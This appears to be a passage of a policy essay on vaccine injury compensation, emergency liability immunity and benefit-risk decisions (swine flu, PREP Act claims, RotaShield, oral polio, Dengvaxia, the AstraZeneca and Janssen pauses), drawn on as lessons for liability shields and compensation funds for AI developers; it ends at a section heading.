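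A levy per use is practical for scans. If hospitals ran 50 million scans a year through such software and paid $1 for each, the fund would collect $50 million, enough for about 360 awards of the size the vaccine programme paid in 2025. A levy per use would be harder to apply to general-purpose AI. The same model may suggest a recipe to one user and help another break into a computer network, so a flat charge would fall mostly on harmless uses. Nobody can count the uses of a model that people download and run on their own machines.

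A catastrophe would overwhelm the fund even if its victims and cause were obvious. At $250,000 for each death, the $4.66 billion in the vaccine fund would cover about 18,600 deaths. A disaster that killed a million people would require $250 billion all at once, whereas the vaccine programme pays about a thousand claims a year and collects new tax as it does so. The government could borrow the difference if it was still functioning and lenders still trusted it. An AI fund would also have to set its levy years in advance, with no past claims to help estimate how likely such a disaster was.

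## What happens when makers cannot be sued in an emergency?

In an emergency, American law protects makers more and pays injured people less than it does under the childhood programme, which covers vaccines taken in ordinary times. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, almost nobody can sue over a COVID-19 vaccine, and the fund that replaces lawsuits had paid only 60 COVID-19 claims by June 2026. In 1976 the government protected vaccine makers on terms that were much more generous to the injured. Two recent bills to shield AI developers included no compensation fund.

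### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early in 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new strain of swine flu. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for money to vaccinate the whole country. On 5 January, before the outbreak, a government health official had already warned that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business, according to the chronology in Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

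The makers tried to buy insurance. American insurers would cover the first $12.5 million of each company's losses, for high fees, but no insurer at home or abroad would cover losses above that. By the end of July, insurers would not cover the makers on any terms. Their caution made sense, because when tens of millions of people are injected within a few months, many will fall ill soon afterwards by chance, and a company has to pay lawyers even in the lawsuits it wins.

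Congress responded with the *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976*, which became law on 12 August. Anyone harmed by the vaccine had to sue the federal government instead of the maker, but could use any legal argument that would have worked against the maker, including strict liability. The government could then recover its money from a negligent company.

The epidemic never came. When the government halted the programme on 16 December, about 45 million Americans had received the vaccine and nobody had reported a case of swine flu outside the Fort Dix cluster, according to Klein on the History Channel's website. But the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people who received it, or roughly 450 in all.

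In the lawsuits that followed, the government agreed that people who developed the syndrome after vaccination had to prove only that the vaccine caused it. That could still be difficult, as it was for one man who fell ill 16 weeks after his injection. By 1985 the government had paid $90 million, or $2 for each person vaccinated.

### Who is immune under the PREP Act?

Congress passed the PREP Act when officials feared a bird flu pandemic. The Act lets the health secretary declare that a disease or other threat is, or may become, a public health emergency. The secretary specifies how long the declaration lasts and which products it covers. These can include vaccines, drugs, tests and masks.

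While a declaration is in force, people cannot sue the company that made the product, the firms that distributed it, the officials who planned its use, or the doctor or pharmacist who gave it to them. The Act bars claims for death, physical or mental injury, fear of future injury, damaged property and lost business. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023) explains that the injured can seek compensation only through a federal programme.

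The time limit can be extended. The PREP Act declaration for COVID-19 took effect in February 2020. The government ended its general public health emergency in May 2023, but the health department later extended the declaration to the end of 2029.

The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The victim has to show more than recklessness. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. The victim has to prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" of ordinary lawsuits.

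If Cutter had sold its polio vaccine under such a declaration, Anne Gottsdanker's family would have lost, even with proof that the company was careless. The exception may not cover concealment either. If a company hid a rare but serious side effect of a vaccine that still did far more good than harm, a victim could prove the deceit and still lose, because the risk was unlikely to outweigh the benefit.

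### Sixty payments from 14,152 claims

The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, a fund run by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), replaces lawsuits. People have one year to claim. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes that the year starts when they receive the product, so someone whose symptoms first appear 13 months later is too late to claim.

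Claimants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury, unless their injury is on an official table. Falling ill soon after an injection is not enough proof by itself. HRSA staff decide the claim, and an unsuccessful claimant can ask the health department to reconsider but cannot go to court. The programme covers only the medical bills and lost earnings that insurance and other benefits leave unpaid, and it pays nothing for pain and suffering or legal fees.

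By 1 June 2026 people had filed 14,152 claims over COVID-19 products, 11,055 of them over vaccines, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| COVID-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 6,745 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid | 60 |
| Refused: medical records missing | 2,944 |
| Refused: filed too late | 2,633 |
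| Refused: evidence too weak or injury not covered | 1,457 |
| Refused: product not covered or not named | 264 |

HRSA found 1.5% of the decided claims eligible. That rate is a poor measure of how many people the vaccines injured, because three quarters of the refusals were for missing records or missed deadlines. Of the 1,566 claims that HRSA judged on the evidence and the injury, 7% succeeded.

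The pandemic also overwhelmed the programme. It had received 491 claims in its first decade, then 13,333 COVID-19 claims by June 2024. By then it had decided only a quarter of all the claims it had received, according to GAO's *COVID-19*. In February 2023, more than two years after vaccination began, it had not yet paid any COVID-19 claims.

Most payments are modest. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (thevaccinecourt, 2026), a blog post on the June figures, reports four new payments totalling about $393,000. One was a death benefit of $370,376, and the other three averaged about $7,400.

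By contrast, the childhood programme allows more time to file, pays for pain and suffering, and has accepted about half of the petitions it has decided.

### Did the injured have to pay for speed?

Supporters of immunity argue that it gets vaccines to people sooner. In 1976 the makers could not get insurance, and in a real pandemic a few months' delay could kill far more people than the side effects. The effect of immunity in 2020 is harder to judge, because the government also paid companies in advance for vaccines that might not have worked.

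Critics reply that the harm fell on a few people while everyone benefited. Officials urged people to get vaccinated partly to protect others, and some employers required vaccination. The West German ruling on smallpox vaccination rested on the same idea, that the injured had made a sacrifice for the public. COVID-19 vaccines also protected the people who took them, so vaccination was not purely a sacrifice, though that protection does little to make up for a disabling injury.

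Both sides have a point, and the 1976 law largely satisfied both. It freed the makers from lawsuits by injured people without taking away those people's right to full damages. Decent compensation for COVID-19 vaccine injuries would also have been affordable. Paying all 11,055 vaccine claims at $138,000 each, the childhood programme's average award in fiscal 2025, would have cost the government about $1.5 billion, or less than $6 for each of the roughly 270 million Americans vaccinated. Many of those claims probably concern illnesses the vaccine did not cause, though better terms would also have attracted more claims.

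Congress has not settled on a remedy. The Doggett and Smucker bill would solve many of these problems by moving COVID-19 vaccines into the childhood programme. In 2025, Representative Thomas Massie proposed repealing the PREP Act. Repeal would let injured people sue, but makers might again be unable to get insurance in the next pandemic.

Lawsuits have narrowed the Act's protection slightly. In March 2025 the North Carolina Supreme Court allowed a mother and her 14-year-old son to sue after a clinic at a school gave him a COVID-19 vaccine without consent. The judges held that the Act bars claims for injury, including claims that the vaccine made someone ill, but not claims that officials violated rights under the state constitution.

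### Liability shields for AI developers

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which covers AI that licensed professionals use in their work. If a doctor relied on an AI system that made an error, the patient could not sue the developer, provided the developer had not been reckless and had met certain conditions. It would have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a technical description of the system, including its test results and limitations. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

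Lummis (2025) said that the RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity" and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. This is reasonable when the doctor could have spotted the AI's error. If no competent doctor could have spotted it, the patient would probably get nothing, because the doctor was not negligent and the developer would be immune even if it had been negligent. AIP's bill tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

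An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), covered much larger harms. It would have protected developers when a frontier model helped to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or to cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan and follow it before release, publish a summary of its test results, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

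This would have protected the developer more from lawsuits as the damage grew. Victims' families could have sued a negligent developer over a disaster with 99 victims, but not over one with 100. And $1 billion is far too little to bankrupt a company like Anthropic, which was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $900 billion in May 2026.

Developers would also have given little in return for immunity. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as CalMatters notes in its summary of a later bill. SB 3444 accepted compliance with a similar law in another state, so a company might have earned immunity in Illinois largely by obeying California law.

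OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours more liability for AI developers, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

A month later OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". It said it had backed the bill for other reasons and had been silent on that part. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", which casts doubt on that account. SB 3444 stalled in committee on 22 May. In July Illinois enacted a different bill, which both companies had endorsed. The new law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every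 year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Neither shield came with the conditions that help to justify the PREP Act.

| Condition | PREP Act | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Yes, by the health secretary | No | No |
| Government buyer | Not required, but the government bought the first COVID-19 vaccines | No | No |
| Time limit | Yes, but the secretary can extend it | No | No end date; lapses if federal rules overlap |
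| Compensation fund | Yes | No | No |
| What ends protection | Wilful misconduct | Recklessness or wilful misconduct | Intentional or reckless harm |

The AI bills were stricter in one respect, because a reckless developer would have lost its immunity, while a reckless vaccine maker may keep it. But a vaccine maker has to satisfy the FDA before most people can receive its product, whereas SB 3444 would have let developers write their own safety plans.

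A temporary shield for AI would make more sense in a real emergency. Suppose hackers were shutting down hospitals and the government asked a company to deploy an untested model to repair their software. The company might reasonably refuse if a mistake could expose it to thousands of lawsuits. The government could accept liability for that job, as it did in 1976, and recover the cost from the company if it was negligent.

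Other proposals would limit liability without abolishing it. Under a 2025 version of California's SB 813, a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model (Plural Policy, 2025). The presumption did not depend on an emergency or a government purchase, and it was much weaker than immunity because a victim could still win by proving that the developer had been careless. The idea's backers told Axios that they planned to try again in several states (*Bill spotlight*, 2025). A revised SB 813 became law in September 2026 and gives a California agency until 2028 to act on choosing and regulating such bodies.

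Some members of Congress want to make AI developers more liable. One House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In September 2026, senators were negotiating another bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The Senate bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so victims could lose rights in states with stronger laws.

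## Can the same vaccine be right for one population and wrong for another?

Some diseases are far more dangerous in one country than in another, so a side effect that one country refuses to tolerate may be worth accepting elsewhere. In 1999 the United States dropped RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection that killed a few dozen American children a year and about half a million children in other countries. Its maker then stopped producing it, so other countries lost it too. The problem is harder with live polio vaccine, which can paralyse people who never took it, and with the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia, which put some children at risk while protecting their classmates.

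### The rise and fall of RotaShield

Rotavirus infects almost every child by age five and causes diarrhoea that can kill by dehydration. Replacing the lost fluid usually prevents death, so most deaths occur where medical care is scarce. Wyeth's RotaShield was a live rotavirus vaccine that infants swallowed in three doses.

In trials of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. According to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. By the rule of three, the trials were far too small to rule out a harm to 1 infant in 10,000. The FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998, and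 the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

By early July 1999 the government had received reports of 15 cases among vaccinated infants. The CDC calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, and only 11 of the reported cases clearly belonged in that comparison, so the number was not alarming in itself. But doctors do not report every case, and early figures from a Californian health plan and from Minnesota suggested a higher risk. The CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until at least November, and Wyeth stopped distributing the vaccine. Waiting carried little risk, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. In October Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, and on the 22nd the CDC's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation.

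The CDC first estimated that RotaShield caused intussusception in 1 in 2,500 to 5,000 infants. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) summarises a September 2001 workshop where an expert panel settled on about 1 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000. Some government scientists thought even that was too high. Hospital admissions for intussusception had barely risen while RotaShield was on sale, so perhaps the vaccine had only brought forward cases that would have happened anyway. The panel considered this unproven. Only about 13% of infants had received the vaccine, so any national rise would be hard to see.

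### A million infants in a rich and a poor country

A rough calculation shows how the benefit-risk balance differed between countries. It assumes that RotaShield caused a blockage in 1 infant in 10,000 everywhere, although nobody had measured the rate in poor countries.

For the rich country, the calculation uses 30 rotavirus deaths a year among 4 million births, the middle of the range of 20 to 40 American deaths in CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. It assumes that the vaccine prevents 80% of them, since *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* puts its effectiveness against severe disease at 70–90%. For the poor country, the calculation uses 1 death in 200 children, from VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, and assumes 50% protection because oral vaccines often work less well in poor countries. The death rates from intussusception come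 from Peter and Myers, and the poor country's rate is the highest they report.

| Per million infants vaccinated | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 7.5 | 5,000 |
| Share prevented | 80% | 50% |
| Deaths prevented | 6 | 2,500 |
| Bowel blockages caused | 100 | 100 |
| Share of blockages that kill | 0.3% | 54% |
| Deaths caused | 0.3 | 54 |

On these assumptions, RotaShield prevented more deaths than it caused in both countries. That would still be true at the CDC's first estimate of 1 in 2,500, which quadruples the deaths caused. But refusing the vaccine would lead to about 6 additional deaths per million infants in the rich country, compared with more than 2,400 in the poor one.

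The table's American death rate from blockages may be too low. The Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine* reports one death among about 650,000 vaccinated children, while the table's assumptions predict 0.2. One death is too few to give a reliable rate, but even the 1.5 deaths per million that would imply is well below the 6 prevented.

CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives two reasons why the United States dropped RotaShield. Intussusception is serious, and oral rehydration was thought to prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because rotavirus still hospitalized more than 50,000 American children each year. Schwartz (2012), who studied the committee transcripts and interviewed six former officials and advisers, found that officials also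 wanted to preserve public confidence in vaccination as a whole during several unrelated vaccine scares.

This concern was reasonable, because if parents had lost faith in the measles vaccine over RotaShield, more children could have died than RotaShield would have saved in America. But the decision affected people everywhere, not just the American parents whose trust was at issue.

### Could poor countries accept a vaccine America had dropped?

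The CDC acknowledged in its withdrawal notice that its decision might not suit places where rotavirus did more damage. The bioethicist Charles Weijer called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard to a country where 1 child in 200 dies of the disease. He calculated that even in the worst case the vaccine would cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year worldwide, compared with 600,000 from rotavirus.

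At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2000, some health ministers from developing countries were reluctant to use RotaShield, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005). Wyeth had run most of its trials in the United States and Finland, so the ministers had no reliable evidence that the vaccine would work for children in their own countries. Many of their citizens also lived far from a hospital that could treat a child with a blocked bowel. A minister who approved the vaccine would have had to answer for any deaths from a product that Americans had judged too dangerous for their own babies.

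Participants in the WHO meeting thought that more rotavirus vaccine research was urgent and that not doing it would be unethical, but little followed for RotaShield itself. By 2004 a start-up, BIOVIRx, held the licence and hoped to reintroduce the vaccine (Genome Biology, 2004). Some researchers suggested that it might be safer for infants under 60 days old, but a WHO committee found the evidence insufficient and doubted that many countries could keep to such a strict schedule (WHO, *Safety of rotavirus vaccines*, 2009).

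Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, accept that withdrawing RotaShield was prudent in the United States but argue that failing to test and use it elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. Their moral argument is strong, but the number is probably too high. By July 2011 no low-income country had adopted even the newer rotavirus vaccines, partly because of their price. RotaShield had cost $38 a dose in America, so a poor country would have needed a large discount or a donor as well as permission.

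### The vaccines that replaced it

RotaShield changed what makers of later rotavirus vaccines had to prove. Merck tested its vaccine, RotaTeq, in 69,625 infants. In the six weeks after a dose, six vaccinated infants and five on placebo developed intussusception. GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix in 63,225 infants, mostly in Latin America, and found six cases among vaccinated infants and seven among those on placebo within a month, according to the CDC. Mexico approved Rotarix in July 2004, well before the United States did. This reversed the usual order, in which companies sell a new vaccine in rich countries first.

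Even these trials missed a small risk. Glass and Parashar, in *Rotavirus Vaccines*, report that researchers needed more than seven years of U.S. use to confirm that the new vaccines also cause intussusception, in roughly 1 to 5 of every 100,000 infants. They judge the benefits well worth the risk. *Potential Intussusception Risk Versus Benefits of Rotavirus Vaccination in the United States* (2013) estimates that vaccinating 4.3 million American infants prevents 14 deaths and causes 0.2.

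The risk also seems to vary between countries. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* found no increase with an Indian vaccine, and notes that African studies of the newer vaccines found none either. If that holds up, the countries with the most to gain from vaccination also faced the smallest risk.

In January 2026, the US health department under Kennedy stopped recommending that all children get six vaccines, including the one for rotavirus. After the court ruling against that change, President Trump signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. Shalev (2026), in *Kennedy Cut Six Vaccines; Six Diseases May Follow Measles*, cites sewage tests showing more rotavirus in the spring than in January. This is weak evidence of harm, because rotavirus usually rises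 then.

### A polio vaccine that spreads

After the Cutter disaster, most countries moved to an oral polio vaccine made from live, weakened virus. It is cheap, and a volunteer can give it as drops. It also protects the gut better than the injected vaccine, so it does more to stop the virus from spreading. Vaccinated children shed the weakened virus for weeks, and some of their playmates catch it and become immune too.

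But the weakened virus also paralysed about one person for every 2.4 million doses in the United States. The victims included people who caught the virus from vaccinated children and had no say in the vaccination. While polio was paralysing thousands of Americans a year, this harm was small compared with what the vaccine prevented. But the last outbreak of naturally occurring polio in the United States was in 1979, and from then on the vaccine caused nearly all of the country's cases, about eight a year. The United States began replacing the drops with injections in 1997 and had switched completely by 2000. By then, each dose of the drops carried the same risk as before but prevented much less harm, because the disease had become so rare.

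India was still fighting the wild virus, so it kept using the drops. Bhan and Green cite this as a case where a known risk was acceptable because the alternative was worse. The injected vaccine cost more, needed trained staff and was less effective at stopping transmission in crowded places with poor sanitation.

The live vaccine has a second danger that depends on how many people are immune. The weakened virus soon runs out of people to infect if most children are vaccinated, but if many are not, it can pass from child to child for months and mutate until it paralyses as readily as wild polio. Scientists first recognised such an outbreak in Haiti and the Dominican Republic in 2000. The places that most need the live vaccine are therefore also the most likely to have an outbreak caused by it.

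By 2015, one of the three types of wild polio, type 2, was extinct, but the type 2 part of the vaccine was causing most of these outbreaks. Over about two weeks in April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories stopped using that part in routine vaccination. They had to stop together because a country that kept using it could spread type 2 virus to neighbours whose newborns no longer had any protection against it.

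The plan failed. A draft review commissioned by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that organised the switch, concluded in 2024 that outbreaks had multiplied and paralysed more than 3,000 children. Type 2 vaccine virus was already circulating in some places before the switch, and injected vaccine was in short supply. Health workers then responded to outbreaks too slowly and vaccinated too few children. They relied mainly on the old live type 2 vaccine, which started new outbreaks.

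A redesigned vaccine, nOPV2, is now the main tool against type 2 polio outbreaks. Its makers altered the genes of the weakened virus to make it less likely to regain its strength. WHO authorised it for emergencies in November 2020 and gave it full approval (prequalification) at the end of 2023. Health workers have given more than a billion doses. It has been much more genetically stable than the old vaccine, but it has still started a few outbreaks where too few children were immune, and type 2 polio still circulates.

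### Dengvaxia and the children it harmed

Sanofi's dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, protects children who have already had dengue but can harm those who have not, and both groups may live in the same street. Dengue comes in four types, and a second infection is often worse than the first because antibodies left by one type can help another type infect cells. The vaccine seems to act like a mild first infection, so when a vaccinated child catches dengue for the first time, it may have the effect of a second infection.

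Sanofi's 2018 analysis of its trials covered five years of follow-up in children aged 9 to 16. Among those who had already had dengue, vaccination cut hospital admissions for dengue from about 19 per 1,000 to 4. Among those who had not, admissions rose from about 11 per 1,000 to 16. In this age group alone, the rise could have been due to chance, but it was clear when the analysis included younger children.

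On these figures, if a share *p* of children have had dengue, vaccinating 1,000 of them prevents about 15*p* admissions and causes about 5(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.25. In a district where 80% have had dengue, the vaccine would prevent 12 admissions and cause one. A health minister looking only at the total would go ahead, but the child admitted because of the vaccine would have been better off without it, and a blood test could have shown beforehand that she had not had dengue and should not be vaccinated.

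The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren in April 2016 without testing their blood for past dengue infection, and more than 800,000 received at least one dose. The minimum age was nine because trials had shown more hospital admissions among very young vaccinated children. The dengue researcher Scott Halstead had warned that the risk might really depend on previous infection rather than age. Sanofi could not easily check, because it had taken blood before vaccination from only a small share of the children in its largest trials. In November 2017 it announced that new tests on stored samples had confirmed the danger to children who had never been infected, and the Philippines stopped the programme within days.

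Prosecutors charged the former health secretary Janette Garin, other officials and Sanofi employees with reckless imprudence resulting in homicide. The charges were hard to prove, because dengue also kills unvaccinated children and no test can show whether the vaccine made a particular case fatal. The justice department dropped the homicide charges against Garin in 2025. In surveys by the Vaccine Confidence Project, a British research group, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. American officials had feared a similar loss of trust when they dropped RotaShield.

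WHO now advises testing people before vaccination where possible. Sanofi has stopped making Dengvaxia, citing low demand.

### Whose benefits and risks count for AI?

Suppose an AI system misses one tumour in ten on chest scans. A hospital with good radiologists might reject it, while a district with no radiologist could save many lives with it. If the company withdrew the system after an American scandal, that district would lose it too, as poor countries lost RotaShield. Under a fairer arrangement, other governments would judge the evidence for their own people, and the company would have to keep supplying those that wanted the system. Those governments would also need tests done on their own patients, which health ministers did not have for RotaShield in 2000.

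Leaving the choice to each country works when any harm stays within its borders. Giving a child in India a rotavirus vaccine did not endanger anyone in the United States. Oral polio vaccine, however, can cause harm abroad. In 2022, a type 2 virus descended from it paralysed an unvaccinated man in New York State, 22 years after the United States had stopped using the vaccine. A frontier model that helped someone build a biological weapon could likewise lead to deaths in countries that had banned the model. A government may reasonably accept a risk to its own citizens in exchange for better medicine, but that doesn't entitle it to accept the risk on behalf of its neighbours.

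Bhan and Green propose that a public health programme may impose some risk only if no other way of getting the same benefit would do less harm. A country short of doctors can make a strong case for software that reads scans, but it would have to show separately that it needs a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities in biology, because a narrower one might read the scans just as well.

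## When should regulators pause a product that still does more good than harm?

In March and April 2021, regulators in Europe and the United States paused the use of two COVID-19 vaccines that were preventing many more deaths than they caused. Both could cause a dangerous kind of blood clot, but so rarely that a short pause prevented very few cases. The pauses mainly gave regulators time to work out who was at risk, and regulators were able to pause because people could get other vaccines. An AI company can withdraw a model within hours, but governments have seldom forced a company to do so.

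### Seven cases where Germany expected one

On 11 March 2021, Denmark paused its use of AstraZeneca's vaccine for 14 days. Several countries had reported severe blood clots after vaccination, and one person in Denmark had died. The Danish Health Authority, in *Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold* (2021), said it needed every dose it could get but also needed people to trust the programme. Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, saw no reason to do the same. It said in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) that there was no evidence so far that the vaccine had caused the Danish death.

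Four days later it changed its mind, for reasons given in the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ* (2021). By 15 March, after about 1.6 million vaccinations, doctors had reported seven people with severe clotting in the brain and a shortage of platelets. All were about 20 to 50 years old, six were women, and three had died. The institute estimated that about one such case would have occurred without the vaccine.

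If the expected number of cases was one, seven or more would occur by chance about once in 12,000 times. The real odds are less extreme, because the expected number was uncertain and regulators were watching for many other illnesses, any of which might have shown a chance cluster. But the seven cases were strikingly alike. The institute recommended a suspension, and the government agreed the same day.

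In all, 16 EU countries halted the vaccine, according to The BMJ. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the whole EU, announced that the benefits still outweighed the risks. The agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reports that vaccinated people had fewer blood clots overall than would be expected in the general population. Among people under 50, however, the agency counted 12 cases of clotting in the veins that drain the brain, compared with the 1.35 it expected, an excess that the total number of clots did not show. It saw no similar excess among older people.

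Germany resumed vaccination the next day, then restricted the vaccine to people aged 60 and over at the end of the month. In April the EMA listed the clots as a very rare side effect but still judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

Denmark never resumed using AstraZeneca's vaccine. Søren Brostrøm, who led the Danish Health Authority, said he basically agreed with the EMA. But in the authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*, he explained that the epidemic was under control, vaccination of older people was well advanced, and Denmark had other vaccines. He said he "would not hesitate" to use AstraZeneca's in a violent new outbreak. The EMA had compared the vaccine with the disease, but Denmark was comparing it with waiting a few weeks for a different vaccine.

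### The chart behind the British advice

Britain kept using the vaccine throughout. By 31 March the MHRA, its medicines regulator, had received 79 reports of the unusual clots after 20.2 million doses, or about 4 per million, and 19 of the patients had died. The MHRA recommended no age limit, but on 7 April the committee that advises the government on vaccination, JCVI (2021), said healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine.

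The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), had made charts for the regulator that compared the two risks. The figures below are per 100,000 people vaccinated, over 16 weeks. Low exposure means 2 infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly the British rate that March, and high exposure means 20, roughly the rate at the winter peak.

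| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented, low exposure | Intensive-care admissions prevented, high exposure | Serious clots caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

When infection rates are low, the vaccine would keep 8 in a million people in their twenties out of intensive care over 16 weeks and give 11 a serious clot. The risk of a clot comes only once, while the protection continues. At that infection rate, the vaccine would take 22 weeks to prevent as many intensive-care admissions as it caused clots. At the winter peak, it would have taken less than three weeks. A healthy 25-year-old therefore had good reason to accept the vaccine in January, but to wait for a different vaccine in April.

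The comparison depends on treating a stay in intensive care as about as bad as a clot. The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021) explains that the centre chose intensive care because it thought the two would feel equivalent. About a quarter of the reported clot patients died, so one could reasonably give the clots more weight. But the chart leaves out ordinary hospital admissions, long COVID and the protection of other people, all of which favour the vaccine. The clot figures for young adults are also based on very few cases.

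In May the committee extended its advice to everyone under 40, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *People under 40 years should be offered alternative to Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine*. The April chart had shown more benefit than harm from vaccinating people in their thirties, even at low exposure. But infections had continued to fall and other vaccines were available, so waiting had become less dangerous.

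### Ten days without the Janssen vaccine

On 13 April the FDA and CDC recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Marks and Schuchat, 2021) described six reported cases of the same kind of clot after more than 6.8 million doses, all in women aged 18 to 48. By 21 April there were 15 confirmed cases, and three of the patients had died. Two days later the CDC's vaccine advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

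*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su et al., 2021) gives the estimates the advisers used: for every million women aged 18 to 49, a month of vaccination would prevent 56 intensive-care admissions and six deaths from COVID-19, and cause seven clots. If a fifth of those clots were fatal, as in the first 15 cases, the vaccine would cause one or two deaths.

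That calculation compares the Janssen vaccine with a month of no vaccine. Many women could have had the Pfizer or Moderna mRNA vaccine instead, and neither caused these clots. If a woman had to wait an extra week for protection, she would lose about a quarter of the month's benefit, equivalent to 1.5 deaths per million. The Janssen vaccine would cause about as many deaths, so for her the choice was close. But the mRNA vaccines needed two doses, and local health officials had been using the single-dose Janssen vaccine for people who might be hard to reach again, such as homeless people. This was one reason the advisers set no age limit.

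The same estimates suggest that resuming vaccination at half the earlier pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths over six months and cause 26 clots. Ten days is about an eighteenth of that time, so a ten-day pause would avoid one or two clots but fail to prevent 30 to 80 deaths. The actual number of deaths was probably lower, because many people were vaccinated later or with another vaccine. Even so, the clots avoided in those ten days can't have justified the pause.

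The information that came out of the pause could justify it. Investigators found more cases, and women learned of the risk in time to choose another vaccine. The agencies also told doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, the usual drug, because it might make them worse. The benefit of that advice is hard to see in the results. Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022), in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*, report that the share of cases that were fatal did not fall after the pause, and that none of the patients who died had received heparin through a drip.

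### How the two vaccines left the market

In December 2021, after 54 confirmed clotting cases and eight deaths, the CDC's advisers unanimously preferred the mRNA vaccines to Janssen's. In May 2022, the FDA restricted Janssen's vaccine to adults who could not get another COVID-19 vaccine or would refuse any other. The estimated clot rate was then 3.2 per million doses, slightly lower than in December. Farizo and colleagues concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits for everyone else, partly because mRNA vaccines were widely available.

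Both vaccines left the market because their makers gave up the authorisations, not because a regulator banned them. The FDA's *Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine* records that the company gave up its American authorisation in 2023, when the government's last doses had expired and there was no demand for more. AstraZeneca gave up its EU authorisation in 2024, citing commercial reasons. Fierce Pharma's *At request of AstraZeneca, Europe withdraws marketing authorization of COVID vaccine Vaxzevria* reports that the company had by then supplied more than 3 billion doses and that newer vaccines were in surplus. AstraZeneca had also admitted in court documents that its vaccine could, very rarely, cause the clots.

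### A more common side effect that led to no American pause

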